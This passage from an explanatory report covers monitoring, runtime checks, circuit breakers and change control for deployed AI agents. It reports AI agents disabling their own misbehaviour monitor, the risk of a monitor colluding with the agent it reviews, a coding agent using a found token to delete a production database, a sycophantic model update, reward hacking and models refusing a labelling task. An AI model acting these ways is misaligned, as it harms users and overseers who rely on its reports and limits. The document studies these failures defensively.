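Human review comes last because people's time is the scarcest resource and somebody has to take responsibility for what happens next. In March, OpenAI's moderate alerts went to its safety oversight and security incident teams. Staff saw only the sessions the monitor had flagged, which also limited how much of their colleagues' work they read.

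### Should a model watch its own kind?

According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors, often built from the developer's own models, are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies. One objection is that companies monitor agents because they don't fully trust them, and a monitor built from the same model deserves no more trust. If the model were scheming, the copy reviewing the sessions might decide not to report it.

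There is better evidence for a weaker form of the objection, that models with similar training may make similar mistakes even if neither is trying to deceive anyone. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reviewing. A reviewer that accepts an agent's excuses will miss the sessions in which the agent convinced itself that a harmful action was justified. METR also warned that its methods would not have been reliable if the reviewing agents had been deceptive.

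OpenAI responds that several different monitors, including some built on older models, read each session. Suppose the benefits office runs two monitors and reviews every case that either one flags. If each has 90% recall and their errors are independent, together they catch an average of 9.9 of the 10 harmful cases. If they miss the same cases, they catch 9, no more than one monitor would alone. Even with independent errors, the second monitor raises the number of false alarms from 1,000 to about 2,000, so the office would still need a later layer to sort them.

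An older model may be less likely to share the agent's blind spots, but it may miss more problems for other reasons. Sheahan compared three generations of OpenAI models as judges and found that the newer ones caught more real problems at the same level of false alarms and judged the severity of problems more accurately.

Collusion between an agent and its monitor remains possible. OpenAI said in March that it had seen no evidence of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation, and that its agents mostly misbehaved by trying too hard to finish the job. This makes collusion less likely, but much of the evidence comes from the same monitor that might be colluding. Hall and Thompson are only beginning to test whether models judge other models from the same company more leniently.

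The benefits office can avoid some of the problem by renting its reviewing model from a different provider, but it should first test the replacement on the actual job. Hall and Thompson also tried two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, and both refused to label the sessions. If a reviewer refuses to read a case, the software should count the case as unread and send it to another monitor, because recording "no problem found" would hide the fact that the case was not reviewed.

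### Alert fatigue

People who receive many false alarms tend to check each alarm less carefully, and may stop checking altogether. This is called alert fatigue. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts when COVID-19 set off too many of them, so it also lost any correct ones.

Fatigue can make a more sensitive monitor catch less. Compare two settings for the benefits office, again with invented figures for the staff:

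- With 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, staff receive 48 alarms a working day. They read them with care and recognise 90% of the real problems, so the office catches 8 of the 10 harmful cases.
- With 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, they receive almost 240 a day, which would take 20 hours to read at five minutes each. They skim, recognise half of the real problems, and catch 5.

Even when misbehaviour is much more common, false alarms can outnumber real ones. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches by AI auditors. With a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 5%, that ratio would mean misbehaviour in about 3% of sessions, over 300 times the base rate in the benefits office.

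The office should therefore base its alarm limit on how many alarms its staff can read properly. If they can read 20 a day, or about 420 a month, the last automated layer can flag at most 0.4% of cases. Severity levels also help, because staff can read the serious alarms the same day and a sample of the rest.

Staff will also want to silence recurring false alarms, such as those from family claims. Each exception leaves some cases unchecked. If the rule skips every claim with more than one family member, it will also miss the one in which the assistant copied a stranger's details into the letter. A narrower exception, for files whose owners are named on the application form, removes most of the false alarms and still flags that case.

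### Keeping the monitor out of reach

All these calculations assume that the monitor keeps running. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had disabled parts of its internal system for monitoring misbehaviour (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*). An agent must therefore be unable to interfere with its monitor, even if no one believes it has a reason to. It may bypass a safeguard simply because the safeguard gets in the way of finishing a task.

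For the benefits office, this means running the monitor under a separate account, on machines that the assistant can't log in to. The assistant's software should be able to add traces but not change or delete them, and the assistant should not have permission to edit the monitor's rules, thresholds or list of exceptions. Someone outside the team that runs the assistant should have to approve any changes to those settings.

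The office also needs to notice if the monitor stops, since a month without alarms could mean either that nothing went wrong or that the monitor is broken. The monitor can send a signal every few minutes to a separate system, which alerts staff when the signal stops. The nightly check of payments against traces can also compare the number of cases the monitor read with the number the assistant handled.

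## What can be changed once trouble is found?

When a monitor finds a real fault, the benefits office can respond in at least six ways. The table lists them roughly from mildest to strongest.

| Response | What triggers it | Who decides | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More logging | A suspicion that staff can't confirm from the existing traces | Engineer on duty | Storage, and more personal data in the logs |
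| More human review | A fault in a group of cases that staff can identify | Head of the casework team | Staff time |
| Narrower permissions | A harmful or unexplained action with some tool | Engineer on duty | Staff do that step by hand |
| Fallback system | The assistant is too unreliable for some type of case | Service manager | Slower decisions |
| Rollback | Quality falls soon after a change | Engineer who released the change | The change's improvements |
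| Shutdown | Serious harm that nothing milder will stop | Anyone on duty can stop it, and a senior manager restarts it | A backlog of nearly 5,000 cases a day |

Staff don't have to try these in order. If the assistant is stopping payments by mistake, they should remove its access to the payment system before they look for the cause.

Adding more logging doesn't affect claimants directly, but it still changes a running system. When OpenAI rolled out new telemetry across its servers on 11 December 2024, all its services slowed down or failed, and full recovery took more than four hours.

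Adding human review takes a lot of staff time unless staff can narrow down which cases to check. The office refuses about 10,000 claims a month, and a second five-minute check of every refusal would take 833 hours, or more than five full-time staff. If staff know the fault affects claimants with two database records, they can check only those 1,000 cases, which takes 83 hours.

Narrower permissions stop one kind of action and leave the rest of the system running. Without access to the payment system, the assistant can still draft decisions, but staff have to enter about 400 payment changes a day, which takes 20 hours at three minutes each.

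A fallback system is another way of doing the same job, such as an older program with fixed rules or caseworkers who write the decisions themselves. If a decision takes 20 minutes by hand, the office would need more than 200 people to replace the assistant completely, but only about two to handle the 50 or so daily cases with two records.

Rollback can be quick when engineers know which change caused the problem. In July 2025, a faulty code change disrupted one of OpenAI's models for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search for about 35. Engineers rolled it back, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search*. But rollback works only for faults that a change introduced. If the assistant has always misread duplicate records, the previous version will misread them too. Rollback also doesn't correct past decisions, so staff still have to find and reopen the claims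 that were wrongly refused.

Shutting the system down should be easier than restarting it. Stopping it by mistake for an hour delays about 600 drafts, but if an engineer has to wait an hour for a manager's permission to stop it, many wrong decisions may get through. Restarting is less urgent, so the office can require a manager to confirm first that somebody has found and fixed the cause.

### Checking each action before it happens

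Most of these responses need a person to notice a problem first, but in a runtime policy check, software examines each action as the agent proposes it and decides whether to allow it.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe such a policy as a function:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

*A* is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and risk level. *P* is the list of steps it has taken so far on the task, and *s*\* is the action it proposes next. Σ is the state of the organisation, meaning relevant facts that one agent's steps don't contain, such as what other agents have read. The result is the probability that the proposed action would break the policy.

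Suppose the benefits office adopts this policy: after reading an unverified document, the assistant may not change a payment unless two different people have approved the change. A forged payslip, or instructions hidden in an uploaded file, would then have to get past two people. For claim 58213, the four inputs are:

- *A*: benefits-assistant, version 3.2, which the office has registered as high-risk
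- *P*: the assistant has read the payslip and drafted a refusal, and one caseworker has approved it
- *s*\*: stop the claimant's payment
- Σ: the office's document-checking system has not yet verified the payslip

The policy returns 1 if the next action changes a payment, the assistant has read an unverified document, and fewer than two people have approved. Otherwise it returns 0.

| Proposed action | Has read an unverified document | People who have approved | Score | Result |
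|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the payslip | No | 0 | 0 | Goes ahead |
| Query the database | Yes | 0 | 0 | Goes ahead |
| Stop the payment | Yes | 1 | 1 | Software pauses the case and asks for a second approver |
| Stop the payment, second attempt | Yes | 2 | 0 | Goes ahead |

The software needs to track only whether the assistant has read an unverified document and who has approved the payment change, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole trace at every step. If a quarter of the 400 daily payment changes come after the assistant has read such a document, second approvals at five minutes each take just over eight hours a day.

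The office could try to get the same result in two simpler ways. It could write the rule into the assistant's prompt, which would make violations less likely but wouldn't stop the assistant if it ignored the instruction. Or it could use ordinary access control, which either allows or blocks payment changes, normally regardless of what the assistant has already read. The office would then have to block all 400 changes to prevent the 100 risky ones.

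A second approver may still click through without reading. Kaptein and colleagues warn that this can happen when a reviewer has too much material and too little time. The pause is more useful if the screen shows the unverified payslip and explains why the software stopped the case. The pause also wouldn't reliably catch the duplicate-record fault, because the second approver might see only the same outdated record. That fault needs its own rule, such as blocking any refusal where the database returned two records.

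### Scores, thresholds and missing evidence

Some policies give scores between 0 and 1. In one example from Kaptein and colleagues, a policy on sending data outside the organisation divides the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has accessed by the maximum on the scale. An agent that has read a medical file with a sensitivity of 7 out of 10 would score 0.7 when it tries to send an email outside the organisation.

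When several policies apply, they combine the scores as

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Scores of 0.7 and 0.2 give a total of 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76. The organisation sets thresholds that determine the response. If the total is low, the action goes ahead. If it is moderate, the software pauses the agent and may give it a hint or ask a person. If it is high, the software blocks the action and ends the task.

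The formula gives the chance of breaking at least one policy only if the violations are independent, and they often aren't. It can also combine many low scores into a high one. If twenty policies each return 0.05, the combined score is 0.64, which may be enough to block an action that no single policy would have stopped.

A bigger problem is that nobody has checked the scores against real violations. For 0.7 to be a probability, about 70% of the actions with that score must turn out to be violations. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that testing this requires many traces with violations labelled by people, and that too few are available. The engine they describe, from the company Kyvvu, instead uses the scores as measures of severity. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu. The work contains no experiments, so it doesn't establish how many violations these checks prevent or how much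 useful work they block.

The benefits office can avoid the calibration problem by starting with yes-or-no rules, which Kaptein and colleagues say make up most of the policies organisations need. These rules are also easy to audit because the same inputs always produce the same decision, so an auditor can repeat the check months later. A model judge might decide differently the second time.

The checks work only if every action must pass through them. An agent that can write and run code may bypass them by calling the payment system directly, so the office should put the check in front of the payment system and reject any change that arrives by another route. If the checking software fails, Kaptein and colleagues recommend blocking every action by default wherever regulation requires the guarantee. Staff would then make urgent payments by hand, as with a log outage.

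### Which rules can software enforce?

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) gives a rubric for deciding which rules belong in a runtime check. A rule is a good candidate if it is precise, applying it takes little social or ethical judgement, and the software can observe everything it needs before the action. The rule should also guard against harm that is hard to undo, and the software should be able to record its decision clearly.

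Koch gives the example of an agent that buys supplies for a company. The rule "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" is easy to enforce because the software can check the vendor's number against a list before it creates the order. A rule that a person must approve any purchase above €5,000 is also easy to enforce. The rule "Supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable, and contestable" is poorly suited to this kind of check because no simple test on one order can show whether a ranking is fair. Koch leaves that rule to careful design, regular audits and human review of exceptions.

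Even a precise rule needs the right inputs. If the software looks at one order at a time, an agent could split an €8,000 purchase into two orders of €4,000 and avoid the approval. A policy that also considers the agent's earlier steps can add the orders together.

Applied to the benefits office, the rubric gives results like these:

| Rule | Can software enforce it before the action? |
|---|---|
| No refusal where the database returned two records | Yes, because the number of records is in the trace |
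| The assistant may open only files belonging to people named in the claim | Yes, with a list of exceptions |
| Every refusal must give the reasons the law requires | Partly. Software can detect a missing section but can't reliably judge whether the reasons are adequate |
| Refusals must be fair to different groups | No, because unfairness may appear only across many cases |

A lender's credit checks illustrate the last row. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) considers two groups of equally creditworthy applicants, one of which has shorter credit histories. The lender lowers an applicant's score when it is less certain that the score is accurate. Suppose two applicants both have an estimated score of 620. The lender subtracts 10 points for the one with a long history and 40 for the one with a short history.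 It approves anyone above 600, so only the applicant with the long history gets a loan.

A runtime check that people with the same final score receive the same decision would pass every time, even though the lender would approve fewer people from the group with short histories. To find this difference, someone has to compare the groups' approval rates over many past decisions.

Koch's method is a design aid and has not been tested on working systems. Reversibility is probably its most useful criterion for the benefits office, because it helps decide when a check has to happen.

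### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* records that the agent was working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent was running in the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

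The agent found an access token, a password for software, on the disk. The token gave it broad access to PocketOS's account at Railway, the company that hosted the data. With a single request to Railway, the agent deleted the database's storage volume and the backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

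Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of mistake. Anyone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it. But in Railway's own account, Abdelwahab explains that the same deletion through its API, the interface that other programs use, took effect immediately, with no way for the user to undo it. The agent used the API. Railway later recovered the data and changed the API to delay those deletions by 48 hours too.

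The deletion took nine seconds, so reviewing the trace afterwards could not have prevented the loss. An irreversible action has to be checked before it runs. Several safeguards would have worked in this case: a token limited to the staging environment, a rule that a person must approve deletions, or backups that the same token couldn't delete.

Railway's eventual fix made deletions reversible for 48 hours instead. This is often better than an approval step, because nobody has to review thousands of harmless deletions to stop one bad one. However, it helps only if someone notices the bad deletion within that time.

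The benefits office can sort the assistant's actions in the same way. Staff can correct a draft at any time before approval, so sampling drafts afterwards is enough. Deleting a case record could be permanent, so it needs either approval or a delay. A stopped payment falls in between, because staff can restore the money but the claimant may have missed the rent by then. If the office pays claimants on Fridays, its software could hold a stop ordered on Monday until Thursday evening, giving staff time to cancel it if it was wrong before the claimant missed a payment.

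### Releasing a change to a few cases first

Changes to an AI system, even intended repairs, can cause new faults. OpenAI's telemetry rollout in 2024 began affecting all its products in the same minute. Engineers can limit such damage with a staged release, also called a canary release, in which they give the new version a small share of the work, compare it with the old one, and increase the share if the results are good.

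Suppose the office releases a new prompt that, unknown to anyone, raises the share of wrong drafts from 4% to 8%. If staff grade 50 of the new prompt's drafts each working day, the CUSUM rule takes about six days on average to detect the increase. If the office used the new prompt on every case, it would produce about 1,140 extra wrong drafts in that time. If it used the prompt on only 5% of cases, or about 240 a day, it would produce about 57.

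The software should choose the 5% at random. If the office gave the new prompt to one enthusiastic team, a difference in results might come from the team or its claimants rather than the prompt. Staff also need to decide beforehand how long the trial will last, because good results on the first morning are very weak evidence that the prompt works.

A small trial can miss a rare fault. If the new prompt causes a serious mistake in 1 case in 1,000, a six-day trial on 5% of cases has about a 24% chance of including no such mistake. Even if one occurs, staff may not grade that case. Anthropic's release to a small group did not reveal its server faults in 2025, so the office should keep monitoring after the full release.

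New policy checks need a trial too. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running them in a flag-only mode, in which the software records what it would have blocked but lets every action through. If the second-approver rule would have paused 350 of the 400 daily payment changes instead of the expected 100, the office's definition of "unverified" is probably too broad. The office should use this mode only for a new safeguard, because switching an existing one to flag-only would remove its protection.

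### Circuit breakers

In software, a circuit breaker is a rule that automatically restricts a system when some measure gets bad enough, much as a household circuit breaker cuts the power when the current is too high. This form of adaptive control can act at night or while staff are still discussing the alarm.

The benefits office might base its breaker on the share of drafts that caseworkers reject each hour, which is normally about 4%. When the share reaches 8%, the breaker trips and the assistant loses its access to the payment system. Caseworkers continue to review its drafts, so the office can still measure the share.

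The breaker needs a lower threshold for restoring access, such as 5%. If it restored access as soon as the share fell below 8%, a problem near that level would make it switch back and forth. In this invented run, engineers fix the fault at 14:30.

| Hour ending | Rejected drafts | Payment access with one threshold, 8% | Payment access with a trip at 8% and a reset at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 4.2% | On | On |
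| 11:00 | 8.4% | Off | Off |
| 12:00 | 7.6% | On | Off |
| 13:00 | 8.2% | Off | Off |
| 14:00 | 7.7% | On | Off |
| 15:00 | 5.9% | On | Off |
| 16:00 | 4.6% | On | On |

With one threshold, the assistant regains access twice before the fault is gone, while with two it regains access once, after the repair. The thresholds also have to suit the amount of data. If the true rejection rate is 4%, the hourly rate will almost never reach 8% by chance at 600 drafts an hour. At 25 drafts an hour, two rejections are enough to reach 8%, and the breaker would trip in about a quarter of normal hours.

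This breaker would miss the duplicate-record fault, as an alarm on rejected drafts would, because caseworkers approve those refusals. Restrictions can also be gradual. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose that a bank's agents lose authority in steps when monitoring finds a problem and regain it as they comply. A breaker can do harm when it trips for no good reason, and they also want banks to measure false stops, delays and lost business. Their proposal is still a hypothesis that they have not tested in a working bank.

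### How many people does a fault reach?

The number of people a fault affects depends on how many cases the system handles, how often the fault occurs, and how long it lasts:

people affected = cases per hour × share affected × (time to detect + time to contain)

The office handles an average of 139 cases an hour across all 720 hours of a 30-day month. A fault that affects 2% of them reaches 2.78 people an hour. If staff notice the fault after three days and take another four hours to contain it, it lasts 76 hours and affects about 211 people. If they notice it in two hours and contain it in another five minutes, it affects about 6.

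| Time to detect | Time to contain | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 4 hours | 211 |
| 3 days | 5 minutes | 200 |
| 2 hours | 4 hours | 17 |
| 2 hours | 5 minutes | 6 |

When detection takes three days, stopping the system faster spares only 11 people, while detecting the problem faster spares 194. Once detection takes two hours, most of the remaining harm comes from the time it takes to stop the system. The office should therefore measure both times before deciding which to improve.

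Staged release also reduces the number of people affected. If the office had released the faulty change to only 5% of cases, the fault would have affected about 11 people, even with the slow response.

Two hours is an ambitious target for detecting this fault. The office handles 278 cases in that time, and about six would be affected. Grading 50 drafts a day could not reveal the fault that quickly, but a rule that checks every trace for a known warning sign could. The calculation also weights all harm equally and counts it only until the fault is contained, although a person whose payment has stopped remains without money until staff restore it.

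### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs running models across the company's research infrastructure. After someone decides to stop or pause a job, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds, in which time the benefits office would handle one or two cases. Output also stops if Control Room itself fails.

That is fast, but it would have been too slow for PocketOS. The 35 seconds also exclude the time needed to detect a problem and decide what to do. In March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for coding agents could take up to 30 minutes after a session ended to raise an alert. Someone then has to act on the alert. According to *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026), an earlier alert at OpenAI did not lead to the expected stop.

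OpenAI's rules for training its most advanced models, published in September 2026, address that delay by setting a deadline for responding to high-priority alerts. If nobody acknowledges an alert in time, the training run pauses automatically, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site. Several senior people, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the safety case for each run, and any one of them can veto it. OpenAI said it was still putting these rules into practice.

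The benefits office could use a similar deadline. If nobody acknowledges a serious alarm within 15 minutes, the office's software could suspend the assistant's access to payments until someone does. Staff would need to rehearse this, and the office would need someone on duty whenever the assistant can change a payment.

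## When does adaptation itself do harm?

A correction to an AI system can do more damage than the fault it was meant to fix. OpenAI has described one such case in unusual detail.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, some for deeply personal advice.

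OpenAI updates its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them with several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably added to the shift toward sycophancy.

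Changes that are harmless separately can do this together. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer's total | Flattering answer's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Suppose three changes to an AI system's training each move 20% of the weight to user ratings. The system passes a test with any one or two of the changes, but with all three, training favours flattery.

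OpenAI's prepared tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the release tests measured. OpenAI had to choose between the test results and the testers' impressions, and it released the update.

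The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to please users would do well on that test even if its answers had not improved.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly removed much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems.

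In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That may help, but a flattered user can stay satisfied for months. OpenAI promised more useful changes in a second explanation on 2 May. It would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release, even if the evidence was only testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and fuller notes on each update, including small ones.

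A thumbs-up normally means that an answer helped, but once training rewards the thumbs-up itself, the model can earn more of them without helping more. The benefits office could make the same mistake without training anything. Suppose it adjusted the assistant's prompt every week towards the wording that caseworkers approve fastest. Drafts that mention a second database record take longer to approve because caseworkers stop to look into them, so after a few weeks the drafts would no longer mention second records. Caseworkers would approve drafts faster and reject fewer of them, but more people would be wrongly refused benefits. The office should therefore judge each new prompt by something the tuning doesn't use, such as staff grades of a random sample of drafts.

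Replacing users' ratings with a model judge doesn't remove the problem. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites measurements of reward hacking in models trained on medical grading rubrics, and errors shared by judges from different model families. It acknowledges that several of its claims rest mainly on preprints. It proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update that a model judge selected, which seems sensible even if the problem is smaller than the early studies suggest.

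### Blocked cases leave no outcomes

A safeguard can also remove the evidence of its own mistakes. Suppose the office adds a fraud monitor that flags 2,000 applications a month, and its software blocks all of them, though only 200 are fraudulent. Later audits can show which approved applicants were honest, but the office never paid the blocked applicants, so it has no payments to audit. Its data therefore can't distinguish the 1,800 honest applicants from the 200 fraudulent ones.

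Retraining the monitor on these records makes it worse. If the software labels every blocked application as fraud, the monitor will appear to have been right every time. If many of the blocked applicants had recently moved house, the next version will treat a new address as stronger evidence of fraud and block more people who have moved. Rao and colleagues list feedback loops between people and AI systems among the things operators struggle to monitor.

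The office can recover the missing data by sending 5% of flagged applications, which is 100 a month, to an experienced investigator who decides each one from scratch without knowing it was flagged. As with graded drafts, these applications have to be chosen at random. If the investigator finds fraud in 10 of the 100, the true share among all flagged applications is probably between 6% and 17%. That range is narrow enough to show that most of the blocks are mistakes. At 40 minutes each, the checks take 67 hours a month, less than half of one person's time.

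If staff can easily reverse an action, the office could let a few flagged cases go ahead and see what happens. It shouldn't do this with actions like deleting a case record.

A warning that works can look like a false alarm. If a monitor predicts that a payment will be too high and a caseworker corrects the amount, a later audit will find that the claimant received the right amount. The office might then switch off a useful monitor. To avoid this, the software has to record what the caseworker changed and why.

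### Corrections that chase noise

The number of wrong drafts varies from day to day even when the assistant hasn't changed. With a true error rate of 4%, a day's 50 graded drafts contain two wrong ones on average, but none, one, three or four are all common. Suppose the office's software adds a step of human review after any day with four or more wrong drafts and removes a step after any day with one or none. It would change the amount of review on 54% of days for no reason, removing a step on 40% of days and adding one on only 14%, so review would soon be at its minimum most of the time.

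Late data causes a different problem, even without any randomness. Say the office can review 500 drafts a day, and software adjusts the confidence threshold that decides which drafts reviewers see. On day 1, 700 drafts reach them. Each day's count arrives too late to affect the next day's setting, so the software cannot respond until day 3. The table compares software that corrects the whole excess with software that corrects a quarter of it.

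| Day | Full correction | Quarter correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 700 |
| 2 | 700 | 700 |
| 3 | 500 | 650 |
| 4 | 300 | 600 |
| 5 | 300 | 563 |
| 6 | 500 | 538 |
| 7 | 700 | 522 |

On day 3, full correction reaches the target. But the software then receives the count for day 2, which was 700, and subtracts another 200. Because it keeps correcting a problem it has already fixed, the daily count swings between 300 and 700 indefinitely. Reviewers have to skim on busy days, and on quiet days they have time to spare while 200 drafts they should have seen go out unread. The smaller corrections take longer to reach the target but don't overshoot it.

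The office should use the CUSUM rule to wait until it has enough evidence to change a setting. It should then wait for the effects of that change to show up in the data before making another. Waiting is dangerous if the assistant may be causing serious harm, so the software can restrict the assistant immediately, as long as it lifts the restriction slowly.

### False alarms that stop a service

The monitor that checks letters for strangers' details catches 9 real cases a month and raises 1,000 false alarms. If staff read the alarms afterwards, each false one takes a few minutes of their time. If the software instead holds each flagged case until someone reads it, and the queue is five days long, the false alarms make 1,000 people a month wait five extra days for a decision or a payment.

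Holding the cases is worthwhile only if

precision × harm prevented > (1 − precision) × harm of a false stop

With 9 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, each leak prevented comes with about 110 needless five-day delays. That might be justified if the letter would reveal a hidden address to a violent former partner. For most letters it wouldn't be, especially if some of the people waiting can't pay their rent.

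The same people may also wait every month, because families who claim together often set off this monitor. An average delay across all claimants would hide this.

The office could hold only the letter, which contains the leak, and let the payment go ahead. It also has to decide what happens when nobody reads an alarm in time. Suspending the assistant's access to payments makes sense when the assistant may be wrongly stopping them. When the alarm is holding up money that a claimant needs, it is usually safer to pay after a day and recover any money paid by mistake later.

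### Change control plans for medical devices

Medical device regulators face a form of this problem. They approve a device on the evidence for one version, but the manufacturer will want to improve it. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) calls this the "update problem", in which a regulator can authorise either only the version it reviewed or a system that keeps learning.

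The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a compromise called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without applying again. Congress wrote this into law in December 2022. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced an edition of the same name from December 2024. Both describe a plan with three parts:

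- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It states how often they will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether every device will get the same change.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass mark in advance.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

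The 2024 edition goes into more detail. It asks for tests on data kept separate from training, and for a commitment not to release a change that fails them. It also asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for rolling an update back. A plan may cover retraining to improve accuracy, new sources of the same kind of input, or use in a particular group of patients within the approved population, but the device has to keep its intended use. These hypothetical examples from the 2024 edition show where the limits are:

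| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients | Retraining that cuts false alarms and keeps recall within a set margin | A claim to predict instability before it starts |
| Skin lesion analysis | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
| Ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition, tested as planned | The same retraining, tested against a different standard of truth |

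The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan generally breaks the law. The FDA will also consider plans for automatic software updates, and suggests firm limits on what those updates can change.

Two of these requirements address problems from the GPT-4o case. The impact assessment has to cover the combined effect of changes that look harmless separately, and the pass mark has to be set before anyone sees the results. The 2024 edition also calls for manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Without the comparison to the original, a device that lost two points of accuracy at every update could pass five times in a row and end up ten points worse.

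### What the evidence from cleared devices shows

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) looked at 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), a trade report on the study. For 72% of the plans, the researchers found all four elements they looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. They call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity, but they did not measure whether patients did better with devices that had a plan.

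At least one published study compares a device before and after an update under its plan. Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan, and version 2 adds the patient's age, sex and lung capacity when available. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 identified 37 of the 83, three more than version 1, and correctly cleared 191 of the other 217, also three more.

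These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The plan required version 2 to meet the accuracy targets set for the original device and to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1. Version 2 easily passed the comparison with version 1. The study is therefore good evidence that the update didn't seriously reduce accuracy in these patients, but weak evidence that it improved accuracy. At least one author is affiliated with IMVARIA, the device's maker. The patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, so the study can't show how version 2 performs in hospitals today.

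Ordinary reporting is unlikely to fill that gap. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) point out in *AEGIS* that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline, which does not count as a reportable event. A device that slowly gets worse after a series of updates may never appear in it.

Change control plans are also designed for changes that the manufacturer controls. A manufacturer that builds a device on a rented language model may not control changes to the model, and the FDA asked for comments on this in 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency is considering options ranging from keeping internal records of such changes to requiring authorisation before they take effect. The agency lists change control plans as one possible tool, but has not yet settled what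 a manufacturer should do when a provider replaces the model.

### Freeze the system or keep correcting it?

The argument for freezing a system after approval is that the evidence from testing applies only to the version tested. Each update makes some of that evidence out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released updates that passed their tests but made their products worse. Staff also learn where a stable system tends to go wrong, and have to relearn this when it changes.

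But a frozen system can become wrong, for example when the government lowers the savings limit. A freeze also preserves faults that testing missed. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which had a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This suggests that serious problems often appear soon after approval, though the figures don't show how many of those faults an update could have fixed.

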